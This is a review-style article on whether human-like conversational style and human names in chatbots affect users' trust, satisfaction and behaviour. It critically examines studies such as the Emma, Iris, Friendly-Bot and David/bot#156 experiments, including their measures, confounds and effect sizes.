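# Human-like style and human names in chatbots: effects on trust, satisfaction and behaviour

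## The claim, the design choices and the outcomes

A chatbot is a computer program that people talk to in ordinary language, usually by typing. Shops and banks use chatbots to answer customers, and charities have tried them for fundraising. Designers often give chatbots human-like cues, such as a first name, a portrait, a friendly greeting, small talk, the word "I" or expressions of sympathy. The cues in a chatbot's wording and manner, but not its name or picture, make up its human-like style. Designers add these cues because they believe users will trust the chatbot more, be more satisfied with it and find it more sincere.

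Some research supports that belief. *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (Novozhilova, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Chen and colleagues, who found that a human-like interaction style raised users' ratings of trust and satisfaction. It also cites Shi and colleagues, whose participants found a chatbot with a human name more competent, confident, sincere and warm. But businesses and charities usually want higher ratings only if they lead people to take advice, buy a product or donate. For a human-like cue to have that effect, it first has to make the chatbot seem human-like (perceived humanness) or give the user a sense of human contact (social presence). That impression then has to raise ratings of trust, satisfaction or sincerity, and the higher ratings have to change what people do. If only the last step fails, the cue improves ratings without changing behaviour.

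People can draw different inferences from the same human-like design. In *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, Phillips and de Visser (2026) complain that researchers use "anthropomorphism" for both what a designer builds in and what users infer from the design. They imagine a robot with human-like eyes that moves away when someone approaches. One onlooker concludes that it is frightened, another that it is politely making room. Phillips and de Visser think that much of a design's effect on people probably comes through these inferences. This is a claim of mediation, which needs its own statistical test.

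### One exchange written two ways

A few lines of chat can contain many cues. In an invented example, a customer asks a delivery company what has happened to a parcel that is four days late.

| Moment | Plain version | Human-like version | Cues that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and picture | "Delivery assistant", company logo | "Emma", drawing of a smiling woman | human name, portrait |
| Opening | "Enter a question about an order." | "Hi there! I'm Emma. How's your day going?" | greeting, "I", small talk |
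| Reply to the complaint | "Enter the order number." | "Oh no, four days is a long wait. I'm sorry! Could you give me your order number?" | expressed empathy, apology, "I", polite request |
| Answer | "Delivery is due on Thursday." | "Good news, I've found it! It should be with you on Thursday." | "I", expressed pleasure |
| Close | "Session ended." | "Glad I could help. Enjoy the rest of your week!" | "I", expressed pleasure, good wishes |

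Both versions ask for the same number and give the same news. An experiment comparing the two columns could show that the package of cues matters, but not whether the name, the portrait or the sympathy was responsible for the effect. This problem of bundled cues is common. Novozhilova and colleagues gave one version of an animal charity's chatbot the name Benji, a robot avatar and a short life story (it loved animals and had worked for the charity for two years). Their plain version had none of these but still opened with a greeting and small talk ("Hi! How are you today?"), so a "plain" chatbot in one experiment can be fairly chatty by the standards of another.

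### Why anyone expected an effect

The expectation goes back to experiments that Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their collaborators ran at Stanford University in the 1990s under the heading "computers are social actors". In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) argued that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even while they think it unreasonable and deny doing it. They reasoned that for nearly all of human history anything that behaved socially was a person, so the brain evolved no other way to treat a talking machine. They also argued that the more closely a technology follows social rules, the more people will enjoy using it.

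Their best-known evidence concerns politeness. Nass et al. (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, started from the fact that interviewers who ask about themselves get more positive and less varied answers than third parties who ask the same questions. In the experiment, students took a lesson and a test on a computer, which then displayed praise for its own teaching. Some students rated the session on the same computer and others on an identical machine in another room. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, gives the original study's average ratings as 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, with ten students in each group.

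The computer had no face or voice and referred to itself as "this computer", never as "I". If text alone is enough to prompt social behaviour, giving a chatbot a human name may add little. The designers' claim therefore also depends on the premise that more cues produce a stronger response.

Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 people and found no difference between the groups, which both averaged 5.7. Heyselaar interprets this to mean that social responses to machines depend on novelty and fade as a technology becomes familiar, but acknowledges that people may instead have been polite on both machines because they now assume all computers share data through the cloud. Both groups scored about the same as the polite group in the original study, which is consistent with the second explanation, but the comparison is weak because the studies were run thirty years apart in different countries.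 *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that the theory will hold for chatbots built on language models, because they are still new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. Unlike this prediction, the failed replication is an experimental result, but it covers only one social rule on one old kind of machine.

Another Stanford experiment is more relevant to names. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) asked 56 students to rank twelve items by their usefulness for surviving in a desert, exchange views with a computer, and rank the items again. They told some students that they and the computer formed the "blue team". Independently of the team label, they told some students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer. The team label had no effect. The shared evaluation made students feel more like teammates,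 rate the computer's information more highly and move their final rankings closer to the computer's. A team label is not a personal name, but the result is early evidence that a label alone may have little effect.

Researchers also disagree about whether users consciously think of machines as human-like. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) argued that people apply social rules to computers mindlessly, out of habit and without reflection, whereas mindful anthropomorphism is a considered belief that the machine has human characteristics. A notice that the user is talking to a machine should therefore weaken a mindful response but not a mindless one. In *Anthropomorphism of computers*, Kim and Sundar (2012) tested for both on a health website and found evidence for the mindless kind. They measured mindful anthropomorphism by asking whether the site seemed humanlike, natural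 or lifelike, and mindless anthropomorphism by asking whether words such as likeable, sociable, friendly and personal described it.

Xu, Chen and Huang (2022) object in *Deep mind in social responses to technologies* that a person can call a website friendly after careful thought. They tried a less direct method with 834 people recruited online. One group listed the social cues of 14 technologies, including hardcover books and smart speakers, before judging how much pairs of them differed in social presence and trustworthiness. The other group made those judgements first. The two groups' judgements matched closely, with correlations of 0.94 for social presence and 0.90 for trustworthiness. Xu and colleagues infer that people take in social cues without being prompted to think about them. However, the judgements would also match if both groups had thought hard, and participants compared technologies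 in a questionnaire rather than talking to one.

The three-factor theory of Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) addresses when people anthropomorphise a lot and when they hardly do. *Older adults’ social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* describes the factors. Human-like looks, behaviour or speech bring to mind what a person knows about people ("elicited agent knowledge"). People also anthropomorphise more when they want to understand and predict something that is hard to read ("effectance motivation"), or when they lack company and want it ("sociality motivation"). A designer's cues act mainly through the first factor. The same name might therefore have a large effect on a lonely person facing a puzzling system and almost none on someone checking on a parcel.

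### The uncanny valley

The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori expected people's affinity for machines to grow as the machines become more human-like, drop into eeriness just short of full likeness, and recover only once the likeness is complete. *The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012), an English translation of his 1970 essay, describes a prosthetic hand so realistic that it passes for a real one until somebody shakes it and feels a cold, limp grip. Mori advised designers to aim for the first peak in affinity, at moderate likeness, rather than risk the drop by pursuing full likeness.

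Mori was writing about bodies and movement, which a text chatbot lacks. Applying his idea to chatbots requires an extra assumption, such as that a human name leads users to expect more than machine-like answers deliver. Bae, Lee and Hahn (2023) suggest a similar explanation in *Friendly-Bot* for a result they had not predicted. Their participants talked about personal experiences with a chatbot that had either a robot picture and the name Friendly-Bot, or a human portrait and the Korean name Minzy. Trust scores were higher for the robot version (25.4) than for the human version (21.4). The analysis included only 24 people, and the picture and the name changed together, so the result is weak evidence at most.

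### What researchers measure

*Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (Gulati and Oliver, 2026) repeats the standard definition of trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability because one expects good intentions or good behaviour from the other party. Trust between people rests on perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. Questionnaires measure trust and the other outcomes with short items, mostly on seven-point scales.

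| Measure | Meaning | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived humanness | How human-like the user says the chatbot seemed | Rating from "machinelike" to "humanlike" (Novozhilova and colleagues) |
| Social presence | Sense of human contact and warmth in the exchange | How far did you feel "as if you and the technology were communicating with each other"? (adapted from Xu and colleagues) |
| Self-reported trust | Trust as stated on a scale | "Did you feel emotionally safe during the conversation?" (Bae and colleagues) |
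| Satisfaction | Contentment with the chatbot or the service | "Overall, I am satisfied with this chatbot" (illustrative wording) |
| Sincerity | Impression that the chatbot means what it says | Rating from "insincere" to "sincere" (Novozhilova and colleagues) |

The questionnaire items do not always fit the definitions. For example, feeling emotionally safe in a chat differs from accepting vulnerability, because a person could feel safe and still refuse to hand over a bank card. The scales also overlap. Phillips and de Visser list a questionnaire on "anthropomorphic response" that has sub-scales for trust and satisfaction, and they note that such sub-scales overlap with anthropomorphism's outcomes. Novozhilova and colleagues measured mindless anthropomorphism with adjectives that included pleasant, likeable and friendly, and combined sincerity with competence, confidence, warmth and enjoyment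 in a single score. When a humanness scale includes likeability, some correlation with satisfaction is expected because the two measures share content.

A user can report high trust on a questionnaire without risking anything. Behavioural trust is trust shown through an act that carries some risk, such as entrusting money to the chatbot or following its advice. Compliance means doing, or agreeing to do, what the chatbot asks. In the desert experiment, Nass and colleagues measured behaviour separately from the questionnaire, using the distance between a student's final ranking and the computer's. If social responses are unconscious, as Reeves and Nass held, people cannot report them accurately, so the theory itself gives a reason to measure behaviour separately. A rise in trust is not necessarily good for the user. Gulati and Oliver distinguish trust from trustworthiness, and argue that chatbots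 often gain trust through conversational design without having earned it through performance.

Experiments also need to distinguish how the interface labels the chatbot (displayed identity) from what the user believes it to be (perceived identity). Schechtman et al. had people converse by text with a computer that gave scripted replies, and told them they were talking to either a program or a person in the next room. People who believed they were talking to a person showed many more of the behaviours associated with building a relationship. This counts against the view that people treat media just like real life, because the computer's replies were scripted in both conditions. Experimenters can't assign beliefs, and some people who are told they are talking to a person will suspect a machine. The actual source of the replies can also differ from both the displayed and the perceived identity.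 In the Benji experiment, a researcher in another room typed the chatbot's replies from a script.

### Random assignment and the size of an effect

When participants are randomly assigned to versions of a chatbot, the groups differ systematically only in the version they saw. A later difference between them, beyond what chance would produce, is therefore an effect of the design. Excluding participants afterwards can undermine this comparison. Novozhilova and colleagues removed 10 of their 86 participants for failing a check on the chatbot's features, and people who fail such a check in one group may differ from those who fail it in the other. Researchers also cannot randomly assign users to perceive a chatbot as warm, so a link between warmth ratings and donations is still a correlation, even in an experiment that randomises the chatbot's design.

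Cohen's *d* expresses the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The figures Bae and colleagues report give a *d* of about 0.8 in favour of the robot version, while Heyselaar found −0.03 for politeness. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if a study were repeated many times, 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. The interval for the four-point gap in the Friendly-Bot experiment runs from just below zero to about eight points, so the data are consistent with anything from no effect to a very large one. Heyselaar calculated that a study needs 64 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect.

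Researchers often report an odds ratio for yes-or-no outcomes. If 40 of 100 people comply with a plain chatbot and 50 of 100 comply with a named one, the odds are 40 to 60 for the plain chatbot and 50 to 50 for the named one, which gives an odds ratio of 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no difference. In this example, 25% more people comply with the named chatbot, not 50% more as the ratio might suggest.

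Most studies before 2023 used scripted chatbots, as did some later ones. Participants in the Friendly-Bot experiment steered the conversation partly by pressing answer buttons. Today's assistants run on large language models and converse fluently by default, and Gulati and Oliver list fluency first among the things they think drive trust in chatbots. A designer who wants a plain version for comparison now has to remove the human-like style. Adding a name to an assistant that already chats like a person may also have less effect than adding the same name to a scripted chatbot did.

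## Human-like conversation and ratings of trust and satisfaction

Human-like style can also include informal wording, humour, follow-up questions and a pause before each reply that imitates a person typing. Researchers usually change several such features at once, and many measure satisfaction or something similar without measuring trust. A customer can enjoy a chat and still doubt the answer, so satisfaction ratings may not reflect trust.

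### Informal wording

Liebrecht, Sander and van Hooijdonk (2020), in *Too Informal?*, tried to test informal wording by itself. They built chatbots for a furniture shop and randomly assigned each participant a formal or an informal one. The final sample of 122 people, mostly young and well educated, played customers in three conversations, with tasks such as ordering furniture or changing an order. The informal chatbot used emoticons, capital letters, exclamations such as "woohoo", extra punctuation, contractions and words like "awesome". It also asked "Do you want to change something about your order?", while the formal one asked "Is there something to be changed about your order?"

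Liebrecht and colleagues found that informal wording raised social presence. On a seven-point scale with a neutral point of 4, the informal chatbot averaged about 4.3 and the formal one about 3.4, a gap of roughly 0.6 standard deviations. They also asked about people's attitude to the brand and the quality of the interaction. Interaction quality was their closest measure to satisfaction, and they did not measure trust.

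| Rating (seven-point scale) | Total effect of informal wording | Indirect effect through social presence | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the brand | +0.13 | +0.20 | −0.08 |
| Quality of the interaction | −0.26 | +0.22 | −0.48 |

The total effect on each rating is the difference between the two groups' averages, and neither was statistically significant. A mediation model splits each total effect into an indirect effect, which runs through social presence, and a direct effect, which is the difference that remains between people with the same social presence score. Both indirect effects were significant. Liebrecht and colleagues conclude from them that informal wording can improve both ratings, and they suggest that designers use it.

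A designer choosing between the two chatbots should instead look at the total effect, which was slightly negative for interaction quality. The standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of about −0.7 to 0.2 for interaction quality and −0.2 to 0.4 for brand attitude. These intervals make a sizeable gain in interaction quality unlikely but do not rule out a medium-sized gain in brand attitude.

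The negative direct effect on quality suggests that something about the informal chatbot put people off, even though they liked its warmth. Liebrecht and colleagues had expected a problem like this because Gretry and colleagues had found that, in human customer service, people thought informal messages were appropriate from a brand they knew but inappropriate from one they didn't. Half of the furniture customers therefore dealt with a well-known brand and half with an invented one. Neither the style, the brand, nor their combination significantly affected how appropriate people found the chatbot's manner, so the reason for the negative effect remains unknown. The effect may also be smaller than it looks, because someone in a good mood might give high marks for both social presence and quality, which would inflate the indirect effect and make the direct effect look more negative.

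Even this experiment did not isolate informality completely. The informal chatbot's active sentences used "you" and "I", which the formal sentences avoided, and participants rated the informal chatbot as more personalised. Part of the gain in social presence could therefore come from using the first person and addressing the customer directly. Some could also come from the stiffness of the formal version, which asked whether there was something "to be changed" about an order, wording that few shop assistants would use.

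*Too Informal?* was meant to follow up an earlier experiment by Liebrecht and van der Weegen, which combined many more human-like features. The human-like chatbot in that experiment had a name (Booky), an avatar and 16 features of wording, including a greeting by name, sympathy and emoticons. It did raise brand attitude. The sympathy, the greeting or the name may have produced the gain, but the difference between a significant result in one experiment and a non-significant one in the other could also be due to chance.

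### Replies that pick up the user's words

In *Humanizing chatbots*, Go and Sundar (2019) asked 141 people recruited through a crowdsourcing site to imagine buying a digital camera as a friend's birthday present, then use an online camera shop's live chat. In half of the chats, the replies repeated part of what the customer had just written, which Go and Sundar call high message interactivity. For example, a customer who wanted something light to carry might see the words "something light" again before the recommendation. In Penn State's *Adding human touch to unchatty chatbots may lead to bigger letdown*, Sundar explains that even a small acknowledgement like this can make a chatbot seem more interactive.

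Go and Sundar also varied the agent's picture (a human-like avatar or a speech bubble) and whether the agent was identified as a chatbot or a person. A human operator handled the chat in every condition. Repeating the customer's words made up for the impersonal speech bubble. Telling customers that they were chatting with a person made them expect more interactivity.

Accounts of this experiment disagree about which combination disappoints people. Go and Sundar link the disappointment to the identity label combined with the level of interactivity, and report that a human-like picture can compensate for low interactivity. Penn State reports that customers were disappointed when a chatbot had a human-like picture but low interactivity, and responded better to an equally unresponsive chatbot without the picture. Chen, Li and Ham (2024), in *Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues*,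 describe a third mismatch, between the identity label and the picture. A designer who cites the experiment as proof that human-like pictures backfire is therefore relying on Penn State's account, which fits poorly with the compensating effect Go and Sundar report.

The sample was also small for testing combinations of cues, with about 18 people in each of the eight conditions. By Heyselaar's calculation, two halves of about 70 people each are just enough to detect a medium effect. Testing whether one cue compensates for another requires comparing two differences, and the margin of error is twice as large as when comparing the two halves.

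The benefit of a responsive reply is the most important result for style. The echo changed the wording, but it also let customers know that the shop had understood them, which is useful whoever sends the reply. Either the wording or this information could explain the benefit. Liebrecht and colleagues also report that the picture had no direct effect on social presence and no indirect effect on attitudes or behavioural outcomes, and that every version of the agent was called Alex.

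### Warmth and competence

Marketing researchers often distinguish task-oriented chatbots, which are formal and try to finish the job quickly, from social-oriented ones, which are casual and open to feelings and jokes. Kelly (2024), in *The impact of artificial intelligence chatbots' communication style on customer satisfaction*, tested both styles on 151 adults, using mock conversations from an invented fashion shop. The social version included small talk, exclamations and emoticons, while the task version gave short, formal answers. Both versions were called "Bot", so a human name cannot explain any difference between them. The chatbot resolved the customer's problem in half of the conversations and failed in the other half.

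The social style raised satisfaction, and raised it more when the chatbot solved the problem. Kelly then tested whether ratings of warmth (being friendly and well-meaning) or competence explained the effect, drawing on research into how people judge one another. Only warmth ratings did. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing customer satisfaction with chatbots*, had also found that warmth explained the effect in two scenario experiments. In their work, the effect also depended on whether the chatbot had the role of a servant or a partner.

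The path from conversational style through warmth to satisfaction is partly built into Kelly's questionnaire. To check that participants noticed the style, Kelly asked whether the chatbot was expressive, enthusiastic, entertaining, motivating and friendly. The social version averaged 5.8 on these items and the task version 4.7, a very large gap of about 1.4 standard deviations. Kelly then measured warmth by asking whether the chatbot was warm, kind, friendly and sincere. Because "friendly" appears in both sets, warmth was almost certain to rise once participants had rated the social version higher on the first. The link between warmth and satisfaction was less predictable, but it is only a correlation.

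Kelly predicted that the two styles would seem about equally competent, but planned the sample to detect a medium effect, so the study could have missed a small difference in competence. Participants also judged ready-made conversations, so they didn't experience the delay that small talk adds before an answer in a real exchange. Kelly acknowledges that a social style can take up extra time.

If the pattern holds, a friendly manner may make customers happier with a conversation without making them more willing to rely on the chatbot's answers. Trust depends partly on perceived ability, and friendliness may persuade customers that a chatbot means well without persuading them that it knows the returns policy. Neither Kelly nor Xu, Zhang and colleagues report a measure of trust that could test this, although Kelly's definition of warmth includes trustworthiness.

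### Empathy, humour, follow-up questions and delay

These experiments tested several other elements only in combination. Sympathy was one of the 16 features in Liebrecht and van der Weegen's chatbot, so its contribution to the rise in brand attitude is unknown. The separate effect of small talk in Kelly's experiment is also unknown, because the script combined it with informal language, exclamations and emoticons. Kelly's definition of a social-oriented style includes humour, but the script's listed ingredients do not, so the satisfaction result is poor evidence for adding jokes.

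Follow-up questions are hard to classify because some get information that the chatbot needs ("Which size did you order?") and others mainly show interest ("How are you finding the new sofa?"). Adding the first kind in an experiment may raise satisfaction by improving the chatbot's answers. Go and Sundar's echo is similarly ambiguous, though it contained no question and added no facts.

Reply delay is an unusual human-like cue because it imitates a person's slowness. Sundar, describing the camera experiment, counts fast responses as a mark of high interactivity, but the experimenters varied only the repetition of the customer's words. *Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025) cites earlier research that links trust in ChatGPT to fast responses and to perceived human-likeness. If both links are causal, an artificial pause could make a chatbot seem both more human and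 less trustworthy. Neither link comes from an experiment on delay, so this possibility is only a reason to test pauses before adding them.

### The classroom study behind a common citation

Researchers often cite *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Student Assistants in the Classroom* (Chen, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) as evidence that a human-like interaction style raises trust and satisfaction. In the first of the paper's two studies, a chatbot interviewed 215 undergraduates about how chatbots might help them learn. In the second, a new chatbot, designed with the help of their answers, taught basic ideas about AI to 195 students.

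The first study did not vary style, since all 215 students used the same chatbot, Sammy. Chen, Jensen and colleagues print one list of interview questions in their appendix, and it matches the script in Gupta and Chen (2022), *Supporting Inclusive Learning Using Chatbots?*, which describes the method in more detail. Gupta and Chen wrote Sammy's lines with the help of college students, using slang, emojis and the first person to make it more human-like and build rapport. One line was "Fasho, I can handle that!" If an answer was very short, Sammy could reply that it would love to hear more.

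Gupta and Chen labelled the answers in the chat logs and grouped the labels into themes. The themes showed what students wanted from a chatbot, such as help with course content, reminders of due dates and directions to campus resources. The study could not measure the effect of the chatbot's style, because no students answered the same questions from a plainly worded chatbot. Students' praise is also hard to interpret, because the script had Sammy ask them to name its "best strength" as a potential course assistant. That question could prompt the kind of politeness that Nass et al. found and Heyselaar did not.

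In the abstract, Chen, Jensen and colleagues conclude from the second study that chatbots can be engaging and responsive tools for teaching basic concepts. They mention no comparison of styles and no rating of trust there. Engagement with a single teaching chatbot could come from its style, its novelty, its subject or the chance to ask questions at any hour. The paper supports the claim that students can find such a chatbot useful, and it includes ideas about what to build. It is not evidence that human-like style raises trust or satisfaction, so if this is the paper Novozhilova and colleagues meant, their citation does not support that claim.

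Some of the confusion may come from the surname Chen. Chen, Li and Ham cite "Chen et al. (2023)" as showing that phrases such as "how can I help you?" make users feel they are talking to people and increase satisfaction. The classroom paper appeared online in 2022 and in a journal volume dated 2023, so a reader could easily confuse the two references. The result Chen, Li and Ham describe also concerns only satisfaction, not trust.

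### Experiments closer to trust

Chen, Li and Ham measured how willing people said they were to give a chatbot personal information. This fits the definition of trust as accepting vulnerability better than a question about enjoyment does, because the information could be misused. Their experiment used a hypothetical scenario and tested each combination of conversational style (human-like or mechanical) and appearance (more or less human-like).

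The human-like style increased people's stated willingness to disclose, and their sense of security partly accounted for the link. Willingness was also higher when the chatbot's appearance and style matched. Chen, Li and Ham explain this with expectancy violation, the idea that people react badly when something differs from what they expected. On that account, a human face leads people to expect human-like conversation in a way that a plain logo doesn't, so they react badly to mechanical sentences. The same friendly wording could therefore have different effects depending on the picture beside it.

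In contrast, Cox and Ooi (2022) found that a formal style may encourage people to disclose sensitive health information, according to Chen, Li and Ham's review of earlier studies. A patient describing symptoms may want a chatbot to sound professional and find a cheerful "woohoo" inappropriate. Moreover, participants in the hypothetical scenario did not disclose any actual information.

In *Effects of Humanlikeness and Conversational Breakdown on Trust in Chatbots*, Law, Følstad and van As (2022) examined trust directly, including what happens when a conversation with a customer-service chatbot breaks down. They conclude that their observations "challenge the effect of humanlikeness on trust". Breakdowns damaged trust, but the damage did not carry over to the next task. These findings fit the expectation from the warmth results that trust depends heavily on whether the chatbot works. They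 do not prove it, because an experiment can fail to find an effect of human-likeness for other reasons, including weak cues or too few participants.

Experiments therefore provide some evidence that a human-like style increases satisfaction and willingness to disclose, but weaker evidence that it increases trust. Kelly found that the social style had less effect on satisfaction when the chatbot could not solve the problem, so the gain in satisfaction depends on good service.

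### When every version is fluent

Language models already converse in a human-like style by default. Designers therefore need to know whether a more human-like style still improves ratings when all versions are fluent, and whether it improves ratings of trust as well as satisfaction.

In *How Chatbots’ Conversation Skills Influence Users’ Satisfaction*, Jin and Li (2026) showed 357 people in China screenshots of a chatbot recommending a blender on the shopping app Taobao. They adapted the conversations from real customer-service exchanges rather than using a live language model. In half of the conversations, the chatbot tailored its recommendation to what the customer had said, for instance by referring to smoothies for workouts. In the other half, it gave generic replies such as "This is a good blender". Jin and Li also varied whether the chatbot changed its vocabulary and sentence structure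 from one reply to the next or repeated nearly the same wording.

Satisfaction averaged 5.6 on a seven-point scale for tailored replies and 4.0 for generic ones. Varied phrasing raised satisfaction from 5.3 to 5.9 when the replies were tailored, but made no significant difference when they were generic. This agrees with Kelly's finding that social style worked better when the chatbot solved the problem.

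The size of the effects is uncertain because some of the reported statistics cannot be right as they stand. The test of the combined effect has 88 degrees of freedom, which depend on sample size, but an analysis of all 357 people in four groups would have 353. The test statistic for tailoring is also too small for a gap of 1.6 points. If the groups were similar in size, individual ratings would have to vary more than a seven-point scale allows. These could be errors in the reporting rather than in the data.

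In a second study, Jin and Li recorded the brain activity of 37 students who saw all four kinds of conversation about 20 products and rated their satisfaction. Tailored replies raised perceived warmth or competence, which was associated with greater social presence and, through it, greater satisfaction. Competence had no such role in Kelly's experiment, probably because Jin and Li changed what the chatbot told the customer, while Kelly changed its manner. Unlike an emoticon, an answer that fits the request is evidence of ability. The brain recordings showed a stronger response to tailored replies with varied phrasing, which Jin and Li interpret as emotional and motivational engagement. They did not measure trust in either study.

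Language models vary their phrasing anyway, so most chatbots built on them already have whatever benefit varied phrasing brings. The experiment does not show whether extra small talk or sympathy would improve ratings further.

In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let users set the style of a live model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Sixty people talked to it about handling stress, making sense of a nightmare and leading a difficult team. They could set eight sliders, with labels such as vibrancy, engagement, decency and subservience, from 1 to 5. With every message, the system added the current settings to the model's instructions, along with a description of the behaviour each setting required. Once the conversation had started, users could change only one slider per turn.

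Participants found the chatbot more human-like and reported greater trust. They also valued being able to adjust its style with sliders, so it is hard to attribute the greater trust to the style itself. People may trust a system more because they can adjust it, whatever settings they choose. All 60 participants had the sliders and chose their own settings. Comparing those who chose a warm chatbot with those who chose a reserved one would therefore mix the effect of style with differences between the people.

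People chose engagement, decency and a readiness to serve in all three tasks, but their other choices changed with the task and during the conversation. An experiment that compares one friendly version with one plain version averages over users who want different things, so it could find no difference in satisfaction even if style matters a good deal to individuals.

People can also differ in how human-like they find the same product, even when researchers have not altered it. Yazan and colleagues surveyed 173 people in the United States who had used both ChatGPT and Google. Of these, 113 used both every day, and 60 used Google daily but ChatGPT only weekly or monthly. On a five-point scale, the daily ChatGPT users gave ChatGPT average ratings of 4.3 for trustworthiness and 4.0 for human-like qualities, compared with 3.5 and 3.0 from the less frequent users. The two groups trusted Google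 about equally, so the daily ChatGPT users did not simply trust technology more in general.

Respondents who reported high trust in ChatGPT often also rated it as highly human-like. Seventy per cent of daily users scored high on both, compared with 33% of less frequent users, while 38% of the less frequent users scored low on both. This pattern has several possible causes. A human-like manner may build trust, people who already trust ChatGPT may use it more and come to see it as human-like, or good experiences with its answers may improve both ratings. Yazan and colleagues measured trust and human-likeness with one question each and did not vary ChatGPT's style, so their survey cannot separate these explanations.

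They also asked whether people would prefer ChatGPT for being human-like even if it gave incorrect or misleading information. Daily users leaned towards agreement (an average of 3.5) and less frequent users towards disagreement (2.7). Daily users gave almost the same answer when the stated benefit was ease of use or a conversational manner, so their answers may reflect a general liking for ChatGPT more than a specific wish for it to be human-like. Still, the question separates liking a chatbot's company from believing its answers are right, which a satisfaction score combines.

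Researchers could use the slider system to run the missing experiment. They could assign the settings at random instead of letting users choose them, keep the facts in the replies the same, and ask separately whether people enjoyed the conversation and whether they would rely on the answer. Some of the answers should contain mistakes, because a style that raises trust equally in right and wrong answers doesn't help users tell them apart.

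## What a human name does by itself

A name is one of the easiest human-like cues to add, because a designer can change "Assistant" to "Emma" without rewriting anything else. But researchers rarely change only the name. They usually want the human-like version to seem as human as possible, so they also add friendlier wording, a portrait, a voice or a life story like that of the charity chatbot Benji. Many results that people cite as effects of a name are therefore effects of several cues combined.

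### Emma and Iris

Araujo (2018), in *Living up to the chatbot hype*, asked people to change the delivery address of an invented flower order by chatting with either Emma or ChatBotX. Emma wrote informally, and people began and ended the chat with "hello" and "goodbye". ChatBotX used formal, computer-like language, and people typed "start" and "quit". Neither had a picture. Among the 175 people analysed, Emma scored 1.2 points higher than ChatBotX on a seven-point scale of mindful anthropomorphism and 1.4 points higher on a ten-point scale of mindless anthropomorphism.

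Satisfaction and attitude to the company did not differ significantly, but people who had used Emma reported a stronger emotional connection with the company, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Araujo's confidence interval for that difference is very narrow because its standard error is only about a sixth of what a sample of this size should produce. With a more realistic error, the interval would run from just above zero to about one point.

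Araujo concludes that human-like language or a human name was enough to make the chatbot seem human. The experiment cannot show which of them mattered, because participants used either an informal chatbot named Emma or a formal one named ChatBotX.

Researchers also cite *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014), an experiment that put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some drove a car that could steer and control its own speed, and some had the same self-driving car with the name Iris, a female identity and a recorded human voice. The experimenter explained the unnamed self-driving car's features from a script, while the recorded voice read out much the same script for Iris, so the two groups also differed in who explained the car to them.

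The Iris group rated the car as better able to think and sense its surroundings (*d* = 0.65), but did not report significantly more trust than the plain self-driving group. Waytz and colleagues then staged a crash that was almost impossible to avoid. Observers rated from video how startled each driver looked, and sensors recorded the change in heart rate. On the two measures combined, the Iris group stayed calmer (*d* = 0.68). Waytz and colleagues treat the drivers' calm as behavioural trust, although they did not show it by choosing to take a risk. A steady human voice might calm a driver regardless of the car's name.

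| Study | Human name | Plain version | What changed along with the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waytz and colleagues | Iris | no name | female identity, recorded human voice |
| Araujo | Emma | ChatBotX | informal wording, "hello" and "goodbye" instead of "start" and "quit" |
| Bae and colleagues | Minzy | Friendly-Bot | human portrait instead of a robot picture |

In Go and Sundar's camera-shop experiment, the "identity cue" was the label "chatbot" or "human", not a name, so it does not isolate the effect of a name either.

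### Separating a name from a style

A factorial experiment solves the problem by testing every combination of the cues. Two names and two styles make four versions of the chatbot, and the researcher randomly assigns people to them. The averages below are invented and represent trust on a seven-point scale.

| Invented averages | Plain style | Human-like style | Effect of style |
|---|---|---|---|
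| Code as a name | 4.0 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| Human name | 4.1 | 5.0 | +0.9 |
| Effect of name | +0.1 | +0.5 | |

The main effect of the name is the average of its effects in the two styles, (0.1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.3. Likewise, the main effect of the style is (0.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.7. The name's effect is 0.4 points larger for the human-like chatbot than for the plain one, and this difference is the interaction.

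An experiment that bundled the name and style would include only the top-left and bottom-right versions. It would show a gain of 1.0, which a careless reader might credit entirely to the name. The gain would also be 1.0 if the style caused all of it and the name had no effect.

The interaction matters to designers because the main effect of 0.3 is an average of two different effects. Adding a name would gain 0.1 for the plain chatbot and 0.5 for the human-like one. A main effect near zero can likewise occur when a name helps in one style and does harm in the other.

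### David and bot#156

*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) used this kind of design with three cues. Participants asked a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser's name was either David or bot#156, its picture showed either a person or a computer, and it communicated in either a human-like or a machine-like way. The communication cue combined several features, including friendly tone, small talk and the dots that appear while a reply is on its way.

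The three cues made eight versions. Of the 1,430 people who finished the study, 1,256 passed the attention checks and entered the analysis, which leaves roughly 157 per version and 628 for each name. More than 90% were in the United States. They followed suggested prompts, received a concrete investment recommendation and then rated the adviser on seven-point scales. Reani and colleagues report these averages for perceived humanness:

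| Cue | Human-like version | Machine-like version | Difference | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 4.00 | 3.71 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Picture | 3.95 | 3.75 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Name | 3.86 | 3.85 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

The name made practically no difference. Based on the spread of the ratings, the 95% confidence interval for its effect is about −0.17 to 0.19 points, and the top of that range is only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Communication and the picture also had small effects, and the picture's was only borderline significant.

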